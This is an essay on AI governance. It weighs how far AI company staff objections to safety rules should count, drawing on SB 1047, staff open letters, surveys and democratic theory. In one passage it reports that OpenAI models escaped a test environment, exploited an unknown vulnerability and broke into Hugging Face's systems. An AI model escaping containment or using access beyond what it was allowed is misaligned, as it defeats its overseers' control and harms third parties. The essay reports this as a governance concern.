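# How much staff objection should weigh against mandated AI safety requirements

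## What AI staff have objected to, and the ways an objection can count

In the summer of 2024, the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required companies building the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and put safeguards in place. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. While the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter supporting it, and 37 of them worked for companies that opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

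Governments and company executives impose safety rules on the people who build AI, and some of those people object, in public letters, in meetings or by resigning. The lawmaker or executive who made the rule then has to decide how much weight to give the objection. A single objection often contains several claims, and some can be right even if others are wrong.

A developer is a company that builds AI models, and its staff are the engineers and researchers it employs. A mandated requirement is a safety measure that staff must follow even if they disagree. A staff objection is a reason, refusal or threat that employees put forward against such a requirement. Staff usually object that a requirement is too strict, although the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted a rule that several of their employers were resisting. Risk-bearers are everyone who would be harmed if the system failed. Most of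 them don't work for a developer, so they can't sign a staff letter.

### Legal mandates and leadership mandates

A legal mandate comes from a legislature or regulator. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, adopted in 2026, was the first law in the United States to require outside safety auditors, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. A leadership mandate comes from the company's own executives. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.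 Any employees working with it lost access, whether or not they agreed with the decision.

Whether a requirement comes from company leadership or from law affects what an objection can achieve. Executives can withdraw their own rule, so an employee with a good argument can take it to them. A statute binds the employer too, so a manager who agrees with the objection still cannot waive the requirement. Employees can easily confuse the two, because a law usually reaches an engineer as an internal procedure, and the company may have added steps that the law doesn't require. An objection to one of those added steps is an objection to a leadership mandate, even if the company's form names a statute.

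Voluntary company rules can become law. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 made developers' voluntary testing and security commitments legally binding, according to the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. During the hearings on SB 1047, Wiener had argued that nobody knows who will run these companies in five years, or what profit pressures they will face. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. In 2022, he said, Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval, in breach of internal safety rules. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied only that company policy protects employees' right to raise issues. If he is right, the rules that leadership had set for staff were not upheld when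 a large partner was in a hurry.

### Who opposed SB 1047, and who backed it

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train or that needed more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to test whether these models could enable attacks on public infrastructure, highly damaging cyberattacks or mass-casualty events, or help someone make chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear weapons. They would also have had to be able to switch off the models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have protected employees who reported a dangerous model to the state's attorney general or labor commissioner.

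The requests to veto SB 1047 came largely from companies and organisations that represent them. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the least favourable places in the world to develop AI. Meta predicted that it would deter innovation. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight groups, listed in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, warned of compliance costs. They also complained that nobody could tell which models the bill covered, because the threshold depended on an average market price for cloud computing and large customers negotiate their own prices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), two technology trade associations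 also warned that the bill would damage national security.

The most detailed objection concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and alter for free. Meta argued that developers would stop publishing these models if they feared being held responsible for whatever strangers did with them. Startups build products on such models, so losing access to new ones could hurt them even though the bill's $100 million threshold exempted them. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, made the same argument. Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, and more than 130 startup founders made a cruder claim, that software developers might go to jail merely for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this. The bill required developers to submit test results to the state, and its criminal penalty was for perjury, meaning lying about a model's design or testing.

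None of this is evidence of what the companies' employees thought. Executives and lawyers decide a company's objection with liability and competitors in mind, and its engineers may agree, disagree or never have heard of it. The letter of the 113 showed how much employees' views can differ from their company's position. Citing a count by the San Francisco Standard, Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* listed 37 dissenting employees: 19 at Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The other signatories included former employees of those companies and people at Anthropic, a rival developer whose chief executive had cautiously welcomed the amended bill. The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies, meaning those with the most advanced models, to test whether their models could cause severe harm.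 Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* published the statement with a slightly higher count of about 120 names.

A few staff did ask Newsom for the veto, in an *Open Letter* with 228 signatories. Most signatories were founders, investors, academics and policy advocates, but seven gave Meta, OpenAI, Google or the chipmaker NVIDIA as their employer. (Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a professor at New York University.) Siddhartha Jain, a senior research scientist at NVIDIA, made in his own name an argument that Meta also made. He said that open-source work relies on models that big organisations train and give away, and that the bill would make giving them away too risky.

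At OpenAI, Google and Meta, 37 employees signed for SB 1047 and five against, with Meta's staff split three to three. This roughly seven-to-one ratio shouldn't be read as a poll result, because employees who disagreed with their company's public stance had a reason to sign something, while those who agreed could leave the matter to its lobbyists. The 37 signatures do show that the people who would have had to carry out the bill did not all oppose it, and that some supported it strongly enough to contradict their employer in public.

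Newsom (2024) did not fully accept either side's case. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, so it might give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved as dangerous or more so. That objection is hard to use as an argument for lighter rules. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Like the companies, he worried about curtailing innovation, but he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

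Three state laws have followed. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both date from 2025, and the Illinois law, with its outside auditors, came after them. Newsom himself has since directed state authorities to draft new safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for frontier models, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*. OpenAI also changed its position and by September 2026 was pressing for mandatory national safety requirements, Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. The 2024 forecasts about SB 1047 were never tested because it never took effect, and OpenAI's change of position doesn't show whether they were right.

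### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest staff letter so far appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signatories observed that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. The letter is a request for the means to impose a requirement later. It is not a staff objection in the terms set out above, because nobody had imposed a requirement.

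*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatories on launch day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the count at 1,324 by 2 August. A plain-text copy of the launch-day list on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named people and 267 anonymous ones. Almost half worked at Anthropic. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided the number of signatories at each of three companies by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced his figures.

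| Employer | Signatories on the launch-day copy | Signatories in Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Together | 1,054 | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn's figures rely on what people write about themselves and include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, though some recruiters and salespeople signed too. The Google headcount appears to cover only Google DeepMind, while the list includes people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business, so the share of DeepMind's staff who signed is probably below 1.9 per cent. The number of signatories kept rising, but even if all 1,324 of the later signatories had worked at these three companies, which they did not, the share would be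 only about 5 per cent.

The 1,095 employees who signed the letter were volunteers, so their number shows only that at least 4 per cent of staff at the three companies were willing to sign. A random sample of the same size would estimate the proportion who support the request to within about three percentage points. The other 96 per cent include people who disagree, people who think the letter too weak, people who never saw it and people who do not sign letters, and the list of signatures doesn't show how many are in each group.

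Several features of the letter also raised the number of signatures or skewed who signed. Its drafters chose wording that people could accept without believing that AI threatens human survival, and thezvi, who endorsed the letter, praised that choice. The effort to collect names seems to have focused on senior people. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that his company had helped to shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees of either company who signed in 2026 were therefore agreeing with their boss, whereas the 15 at OpenAI who signed in 2024 were contradicting theirs, at a company that had only recently dropped exit terms under which departing staff could lose their shares for criticising it. Fifteen signatures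 given in those conditions are stronger evidence of each signer's conviction than several hundred of the later kind, though they are no better as evidence of what colleagues who stayed silent thought.

Companies and staff also both published letters that July. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", 235 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and OpenAI signed it later. Counting those signatures as support from 235 workforces would be odd, and so would counting Anthropic's endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier" as support from its 5,567 employees.

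### What surveys can add

A survey could measure staff opinion in a way that signatures cannot, but there seems to be no published survey that asked the staff of AI developers whether they want binding safety rules. Pollsters have asked the public similar questions. In a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, described in the Social Europe article, majorities in every country wanted an independent body to oversee generative AI. Support was strongest in the United Kingdom, at over 80 per cent, and weakest in Italy and South Korea, at about 60 per cent.

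The closest evidence on people in the field comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public on a narrow subject, AI systems that might have experiences of their own. Respondents rated statements on a scale where zero is neutral and positive numbers mean agreement. On whether governments should pass regulation now, the 253 researchers who answered averaged −0.09, with a margin of error that includes zero, while the public averaged 0.81. But the researchers firmly rejected the statement that governments should do nothing now or ever (−1.17). They also agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now (0.79), about as strongly as the public agreed with regulation.

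On that subject, researchers were lukewarm about who should impose the safeguards but much keener on the safeguards themselves. If staff at developers think the same way about catastrophic risks, they would resist a leadership mandate less than a legal mandate with the same content. But the survey is weak evidence for this, because it covered AI researchers in general rather than developers' employees, and a rule about machine consciousness doesn't affect anyone's daily work the way a security check does. A wider survey of 350 experts, conducted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in 2026, doesn't help much because they were not a panel of company staff either. Most of them thought AI governance was failing, and one of their chief worries was regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the governments meant to oversee them.

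### Why complaints of strictness are hard to find

Most staff complaints that reach the press call for more safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* reports that Josh Engels, who had left Google DeepMind the month before, also warned that AI companies do not know how to make self-improving systems safe. When Amodei called for a slower pace and tighter oversight that September, the objections collected in Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* came from technology executives and advisers to the Trump administration such as David Sacks. By comparison, the handful of employees who signed the SB 1047 veto letter are a thin record of staff calling a rule too strict, and they were objecting to a bill. Outsiders will find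 it even harder to learn what staff think of the reviews and security controls inside their own companies.

We can't safely conclude that staff are content, partly because they may not be free to speak. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024), Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues protested that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies involved (quoted in The Hill). Of the thirteen people who signed, five still worked at a developer, and four of those five withheld their names. They wanted to warn the public about recklessness, but an agreement that stops an engineer from describing a dangerous shortcut will generally also stop them from describing a pointless review.

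The law offers little protection to an engineer who thinks safety requirements are too strict. SB 1047 would have protected an employee who reported a model capable of critical harm, but nobody proposed similar protections for one who complains about tedious paperwork. Those protections are less necessary, because a manager can shorten a review, whereas people who think their whole company is reckless may see no one left to appeal to but the public. Where a legal mandate is at issue, trade associations already argue for leniency, and they have better lawyers than an employee would. Few people would want to be quoted calling safety checks excessive in the same summer that an AI model broke into another company. These last points are inference, since nobody appears to have measured how many complaints about strictness stay inside companies. But they suggest that the public record undercounts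 such complaints, and that a manager who wants to know about them will have to ask.

### Four claims an objection can make

An authority claim holds that a requirement is invalid because the people it binds did not agree to it. It differs from the other claims because, if it succeeds, a good requirement is as invalid as a bad one. Staff who won this argument could veto a requirement without having to show that it is wrong. Newsom could veto SB 1047 because California voters had elected him governor, but employees would need some other source for that power.

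People seldom state an authority claim outright. One signatory of the veto letter, an associate at an investment firm, asked Newsom to pause the bill out of respect for the opposition of brilliant AI thinkers. This could mean that such people are probably right, or it could be an authority claim, meaning that nobody should regulate AI over their objections. The bill's history also shows that consulting people is different from getting their agreement. Wiener's office began listening to the technology industry in the autumn before he introduced the bill, and he amended it in response to critics, but they continued to oppose it.

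Someone making an evidence claim argues that the objection shows the requirement to be mistaken, useless or harmful. Whether they are right depends on the facts, not on the objector's consent. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy organisation, made a careful claim of this kind in a message attached to the veto letter. He argued that SB 1047 would have left companies to guess what a court would later regard as reasonable care, and that the safest guess would be to do what every other company does. A company that tried a new safety method would risk liability if it failed, so companies would stop trying new methods and safety practice would stop changing. Whether he is right is a question for lawyers and for experience with similar laws. A thousand engineers' signatures would strengthen the argument only if the engineers had seen this happen.

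Evidence claims can also go out of date. In August 2024 NetChoice and its allies cited academic research as showing that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. In July 2026 OpenAI's models found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to reach the open internet and break into another company. A regulator who had relied on the 2024 claim would have to re-examine it, although the incident does not prove that AI threatens humanity's existence.

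A burden claim says that a requirement places a burden on staff that ought to be considered. The burden may be hours of paperwork, a late launch, or a project that ends when the company locks away a prototype. The claim can be true even when the requirement is fully justified. It gives the people in charge a reason to look for a less burdensome way of getting the same protection, or to give staff more time. Justifying abolition would also require comparing the burden with the harm that the requirement prevents, which falls mostly on the people exposed to the risk. In the SB 1047 dispute, nearly all the burden claims were about companies: compliance costs, legal uncertainty, and the loss of free models. Staff could have raised burdens of their own, but a company's lawyers would have had no particular reason to pass them on.

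A feasibility claim holds that a requirement will not work because staff will evade it or leave. Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of the small developer Nous Research, told Newsom that his company had already begun moving its offices out of California. Wiener answered such predictions by recalling that when California passed its privacy law in 2018, people in technology said everyone would leave the state, and that this did not happen. He was defending his own bill, and one law is limited evidence, but he was right to check the claim against what people did the last time they made it.

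The peculiarity of a feasibility claim is that the people who make it can also make it true. An engineer who predicts that the team will ignore a rule is partly forecasting and partly bargaining, and so were the employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 after its board dismissed Altman. A manager who gives way to every threat has handed over the veto that the authority claim asked for, without ever hearing an argument for it. But the prediction may be correct all the same, and a rule that everyone evades protects no one. (When the signatories of the 2024 staff letter called testing "feasible", they were talking about something else, whether companies are able to carry out the tests. That is an evidence claim, and people who work on the models are well placed to make it.)

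### One complaint taken apart

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer says of the safety review before each launch, "This review delays my work and catches nothing, and nobody asked us." Complaints like this are familiar in any large organisation. This one combines three objections, about delay, effectiveness and consultation, but a manager in a hurry will answer them as if they were one.

"This review delays my work" is a burden claim. The company can check it by looking at how long launches wait and why, though the length of the wait doesn't show whether the review is any good. If the review takes two hours but launches wait in a queue for nine days, adding a reviewer would remove most of the burden without weakening the protection. If the delay is unavoidable, the company can move the deadline so that staff don't have to work evenings to make up the time.

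"Catches nothing" is a claim about evidence, and it is the part of the objection that could justify abolishing the review. But the engineer's own experience may not be enough to support it. If one launch in 500 has a serious fault and the review catches every such fault, a team that has sent 60 launches through it over three years has about an 89 per cent chance of never having seen it catch anything. The team could hardly tell a perfect review from a worthless one. The company has to pool the results of all its teams, or plant some faults and see whether the reviewers find them. It should also ask whether engineers correct problems beforehand because they know the review is coming, since the review would then be preventing faults without catching them. If the reviewers miss the planted faults, the engineer was right and the review needs replacing, even if it is quick and the company consulted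 everyone.

Engineers who object that "nobody asked us" may mean that the company should have listened to them before it designed the review. The company can fix that by listening now, and it may learn something about the nine-day queue. Or they may mean that the review does not bind people who never agreed to it, which is a claim about authority. Listening to them, speeding up the review or listing the faults it has found will not answer that claim. Only an argument about who is entitled to decide can answer it, and that argument must take account of the people outside the company whom the review is meant to protect.

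Managers can do harm by answering a valid complaint with the wrong remedy. If staff object that a review catches nothing and their manager holds a consultation meeting, the useless review stays in place and staff learn that evidence does not matter. A manager who scraps an effective review because staff were not consulted about it releases them from a duty they owed to others.

The engineer's sentence would also make a feasibility claim if it continued, "so we paste in last month's answers." That would be an admission of hollow compliance, which means meeting the recorded form of a requirement without doing what the requirement was meant to secure. The admission would not make the other three claims any truer. But the manager would learn from it that the review has already stopped working on at least one team, and that the records the company would have used to find out whether the review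 catches anything are partly false.

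## Democratic legitimacy: whose consent a safety requirement needs

An engineer who says "nobody asked us" about a safety review, and means that it doesn't bind her, is assuming that rules bind people legitimately only if those people had a say in making them. The review binds staff, but the company introduced it over their objections. On this argument, the review lacks legitimacy however many faults it catches.

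The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premises are true. Someone who votes against a tax and loses has had a say in it and still has to pay. To show that a rule is illegitimate because people objected to it, staff would need the stronger premise that rules bind only those who agree to them. Few people would accept that premise once they saw that it would let a factory owner who opposed a pollution limit go on polluting. The authority claim is more plausible as a claim that staff are entitled to a say. It then depends on who should have a say in an AI safety requirement, and whether staff have already had theirs.

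### People affected and people coerced

Some political philosophers would give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and others to everyone the decision-makers coerce. The difference matters for AI because a safety law imposes requirements on a few thousand people and protects millions.

Robert Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, set out in 2007 and restated in *Democratically Binding* (2011), holds that the electorate should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He counts all possible decisions to avoid circularity, since nobody can list the people a decision affects until they know what the decision is, and that depends on who votes. Because almost any large decision might affect almost anyone, Goodin arrives at a worldwide electorate. He isn't worried about including too many people. If people vote according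 to their interests, he argues, those with no interest in a question will vote at random and make no difference to the result.

This principle gives a vote to staff, because a safety requirement affects them, and to risk-bearers, because they might be affected by its absence. Staff would be a tiny minority of those voters. Even if all 26,259 employees in Trask's count lived in California, they would be about one in 1,500 of its 39 million residents.

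An engineer who deals with the requirement every day might think equal votes unfair. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* gives her some support. It accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but objects that if people get a vote because of their interests, it doesn't obviously follow that their votes should be equal. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, describes the alternative of giving each person influence in proportion to their stakes. He thinks this fits best if democracy is a method of adding up interests.

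Weighting votes by stakes requires first settling how dangerous the models are, which is usually what the two sides disagree about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a requirement takes 100 hours a year from each of 5,000 staff and lowers every Californian's yearly risk of dying in an AI disaster by one in a million. A resident with 40 years left to live gains about 21 minutes of expected life. If an hour of paperwork counts as an hour of life lost, each staff member's stake is nearly 300 times as large. But the residents together gain about 13.7 million hours, against 500,000 hours of staff time. Staff would have the larger total stake only if the requirement reduced the risk by less than about one in 27 million.

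Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from the narrower principle that those who exercise political power must justify it to everyone they coerce. He adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous life requires certain mental capacities, an adequate range of options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion can leave a person's mind and most of her options intact, but it always invades her independence. Abizadeh adds that democracy requires people's actual participation, whereas liberalism requires only reasons that take everyone's interests into account. He argues that a state that turns foreigners away coerces them, so it owes them a say in its border policy.

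This principle, which gives a say only to the coerced, seems more favorable to staff, but it doesn't leave the matter to developers and their staff alone. A law that requires testing puts pressure on the people who build models, through their employer, and seems to put none on a pensioner whose electricity might fail because an attacker used one of those models. But a law against releasing untested models forbids the pensioner to release one too, just as a law on surgery binds people who will never perform an operation. Abizadeh also claims for the coerced a right to participate on free and equal terms, which he allows may take the form of electing representatives, and an engineer who votes in California can already do that.

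He does offer staff one protection, which is that a permanent majority may not impose laws on a permanent minority without giving reasons. AI staff will almost always be a minority on questions about AI, so lawmakers owe them reasons and should listen to theirs.

Neither principle settles what people with a say may decide. *Defining the demos* criticises the idea of giving a vote to everyone affected, and asks instead what a group may permissibly do. A group's freedom to govern itself, like an individual's freedom to run her own life, normally stops where it would injure others. On this view, the pensioner can have a claim against a staff decision without taking part in it. Staff may vote on how they write code or when they meet, but a unanimous vote to release a model that endangers strangers has no more authority than one engineer's decision to release it. This answers the authority claim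 better than comparing numbers does, because it would hold even if staff outnumbered the public.

### Judging one's own case

If staff decided whether a safety requirement binds them, they would be judging their own case, which an old legal maxim forbids. The requirement takes up their time and delays their work, some of them own shares whose value may depend on the next launch, and most of the people it protects are outside the company. Even honest staff can notice these burdens more readily than dangers that fall mostly on others.

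Executives are in the same position, with more money at stake, and SB 1047 would have left them in it. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) supported the bill and called it light-touch partly because it relied on companies' own assessments of risk. That reliance should have made the bill easier for companies to accept, but it also meant that a developer would assess the risks of its own model.

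The public is an interested party too, since voters can demand safety paperwork that other people will have to complete. If having an interest disqualified people, nobody could decide anything about AI risk, because everyone bears either the burden of a requirement or the danger of going without it. The maxim that no one should judge their own case is more useful for comparing possible judges. A staff ballot counts the people who bear the burden and leaves out nearly everyone who bears the risk, while a legislature answers to both groups. A legislature may undervalue a heavy burden that falls on a small group, which is a good reason to let staff appeal to a court or an independent reviewer, but not to let them decide the appeal themselves.

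### The case for a say at work

Staff have a better argument as employees than as citizens. Robert Dahl argued in 1985 that whatever justifies democracy in governing a state also justifies it in governing a firm, an argument philosophers call the parallel case. Elizabeth Anderson, in her 2017 book *Private Government*, compared companies to small dictatorships because managers can restrict what employees say, watch them closely and banish them by firing them. Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defended the comparison between firms and states against its critics in 2016.

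Some economists deny that bosses have any authority. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you one brand of tuna rather than another, since either side can end the relationship. González-Ricoy (2021), in *Little Republics*, replies that the two sides don't have the same power, because whichever side ends the relationship, the employee has to leave the firm and the boss stays.

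He then considers how firms and states differ. Only states can imprison people, but he argues that dismissal can bring poverty, isolation and depression, and that some people fear it as much as they would fear force. A state also needs democratic control over things it does without force, such as making a public apology or deciding how to use its own land. Managers' orders cover fewer subjects than laws do, but employment contracts leave most of the work unspecified, so managers can redirect people when circumstances change. For example, an engineer whom a developer hired in 2024 to train models may find in 2026 that new safety rules require her to get permission for experiments she used to run freely.

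The likeness between a company and a state is weakest when it comes to leaving. Changing jobs is usually easier than changing countries, and engineers with scarce skills can restrain their managers by threatening to leave. González-Ricoy answers that some citizens can leave easily too. The actor Gérard Depardieu quickly obtained Russian citizenship in 2013, but his freedom to leave France did nothing for the French people who couldn't. This answer works well for workers in general but poorly for AI developers, where many of the research staff may be able to leave as easily as Depardieu did. Another of González-Ricoy's replies holds even for them. People can leave a town far more easily than a country, yet residents still have a claim to hold the town's government to account, because its authority over them is ongoing and affects their basic interests. A developer has the same kind of authority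 over an engineer who stays.

He concludes that there is a pro tanto requirement, meaning one that stronger reasons can outweigh, for civil liberties at work, predictable rules and managers who answer to staff. He would still let managers direct the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy*, "workplace republicans" want less, limiting workers' voice to what is needed to prevent domination. A safety review might satisfy them without a staff vote if it applied the same published standards to every team and let staff appeal. Ferreras wants more, and has proposed that workers have their own chamber in the government of the firm, alongside one for investors. If the workers' chamber had to approve every internal rule, staff would hold a veto over leadership mandates, with an argument to support it.

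Even in its strongest form, the argument concerns what managers owe the people they manage. Citizens' right to vote on defence policy doesn't give their country a right to bomb its neighbours. If a developer is like a state, the outsiders who bear the risk are like the neighbours, and giving staff more say in the developer's decisions would not entitle it to endanger those outsiders. It might not make them safer either, since employees who own shares in the company can want a quick launch as much as its executives do.

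One could also give the public a vote inside the company. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. One of his five objections is that these calls rest on weak grounds, and he would rather rely on existing political institutions. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common sceptical arguments only look plausible. If Himmelreich is right, a safety statute passed by an ordinary legislature doesn't need a further vote of the people who work under it. But his argument gives little support to a rule announced by a chief executive, because no political institution made it.

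### Why executives cannot borrow the voters' authority

A Californian engineer who is a citizen can vote for or against the legislators who pass AI laws, but she probably had no part in choosing her chief executive. If he requires approval for certain experiments and she complains that nobody asked her, he can't reply that she had a vote, as a legislator could.

Employees might be said to have an indirect say in how they are managed, because voters elect the legislature, the legislature makes company law, and company law lets managers manage. Christopher McMahon, a philosopher of business, has argued along these lines that a democratic state may decide that firms whose employees have little control best serve the public good. González-Ricoy replies that if a majority voted to give a president unlimited power for life, the vote might make the office legitimate, but it wouldn't make it democratic.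 Owning the company doesn't give its owners democratic authority over staff either. McMahon points out, in an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that lending friends your car doesn't give you authority over everything they do with it.

A legislature can pass some of its authority down to a company. California's SB 53 requires companies to keep their safety commitments, so an engineer can't justify ignoring one by saying that it was only her boss's idea. But executives chose what to commit to. An engineer who thinks a commitment is badly designed is disagreeing with those executives, and they owe her a reason for it.

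Executives have other grounds for their rules. Staff agreed in their contracts to follow reasonable instructions, and an engineer has a duty not to endanger other people, no matter who reminds her of it. When OpenAI closed off the prototype that had helped to break into Hugging Face, the decision bound its researchers without needing their vote. A rule that protects nobody outside the company rests on little except the contract, so the complaint that nobody asked the staff has much more force.

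Public opinion can't supply the missing authority. Majorities in all 11 countries of the spring 2024 survey wanted an independent body to oversee generative AI. Results like these can refute the claim that only a few activists want binding rules, and can show legislators that they disagree with their voters. But the question about an independent body didn't specify which tests a developer would have to run, what they would cost or who would pay the penalty for skipping them. Survey respondents also don't have to write the rule, defend it to opponents or face voters if it goes wrong.

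An executive who treats polls as a mandate for a safety rule should, by the same standard, have given his staff a say in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 survey in which Americans strongly supported giving workers more voice, even after the researchers prompted them to consider a loss of efficiency.

He may say that he understands the danger better than they do. Staff make the same claim about executives and, with more reason, about legislators. The political philosopher David Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that someone has a right to be in charge because she knows better. Your doctor may know what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control your diet. People can also reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and AI researchers do.

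Estlund's point applies to everyone in the dispute. An engineer may understand a model better than any senator and be able to explain why a test is useless, but that doesn't exempt her from running it. A regulator's scientists have power because a statute gave it to them, and they would lose it if the legislature repealed the statute, even though they would know as much as before. Bengio and colleagues fairly described themselves as among the experts who understand these systems most. That was a good reason for lawmakers to read their letter, but their expertise gave them no right to impose the bill, just as LeCun's gave him no right to stop it.

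People don't lose their right to a say because they lack expertise, either. Critics of workplace democracy often object that employees don't know enough to run a firm. In *Firms, States, and Democracy*, González-Ricoy (2014) tests that objection by applying it to the state, where people can vote without being experts in government.

In an emergency, an engineer may stop a launch without waiting for permission, for example if she sees that it is about to expose thousands of medical records. Preventing that harm justifies her decision, but once the records are safe, she has no special claim to decide about the next launch.

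### Laws that lobbyists shaped, and laws that reach abroad

Staff may reasonably doubt that a legislature speaks for the public when companies have lobbied it heavily. Suppose a large developer's lobbyists draft a testing rule that the developer already meets and its smaller rivals can't afford. Engineers at those rivals could object by citing Goodin, who argues that majority voting alone doesn't make a decision democratic, because it also matters who set the agenda. The strength of their objection depends on how the lobbyists influenced the legislature. If the lobbyists argued in public and their opponents could answer, the legislature may simply have learned something. If they wrote the text in secret or paid for votes, the law has a much weaker claim to obedience.

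Even when lobbyists have shaped a rule, the remedy is to publish what they did and take the rule back to the legislature or to court. A staff veto would give the decision to people whose employers may have done the lobbying. The direction of the lobbying also matters when staff think a law is too strict. Most of the large companies that lobbied over SB 1047 wanted it vetoed, so complaints about lobbying in that case were a better argument for a stricter law than for a weaker one.

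Some people have to follow laws they had no chance to vote on. As Bengio and colleagues noted, SB 1047 would have applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. An engineer in London could have had to run tests because of a vote in Sacramento. If that counts as California coercing her, Abizadeh's principle gives her a claim to take part in the decision. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a reply to Abizadeh, would limit that claim to people whom a state coerces involuntarily and indefinitely, which may exclude her, because her company can stop doing business in California. Goodin makes a similar point about tourists, who have to obey local traffic rules without getting a vote on them.

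Like the Londoner, people in Lagos or Manila have an interest in the law but no vote in California. An attack using a Californian model could harm them, and they can't avoid that danger by leaving California's market. If California ought to listen more to people abroad, most of those it would hear from are people who bear this risk.

Non-citizens who work in California have a stronger complaint. They live under its laws but can't vote on any of them. Goodin suggests that resident foreigners may fall outside the electorate because they haven't committed to the country's future by becoming citizens. That reason seems weak for a researcher who has waited ten years for permanent residence. The state should at least let her submit evidence and objections while it drafts a rule. But her exclusion from voting is a fault in the franchise as a whole. It affects tax and traffic law just as much, and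 nobody proposes to exempt immigrants from those laws.

### What a requirement costs staff

A burden claim can succeed even when the authority claim fails. Besides taking up staff time, a requirement can take away autonomy, as when a company closes off a line of research that someone has spent three years on. Security rules reduce privacy. González-Ricoy describes employers who film their workers and listen to their phone calls, and a developer that fears theft of its models has a better excuse than most for watching people closely. Legal exposure is another burden. An engineer who signs a statement that a model passed its tests may worry about being held liable if someone else's test was faulty.

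Staff objections based on conscience are harder to measure. Jacki Silbermann, then a Harvard student writing on labour law, collected cases of technology workers who felt implicated in their employers' actions. Amazon employees who protested against selling facial recognition to the police saw themselves as complicit in the technology's effects. A former Google policy official said the company's cloud business with repressive governments made its workers "an accessory". Silbermann concludes that there are arguments for giving staff a protected voice in business decisions that raise moral questions.

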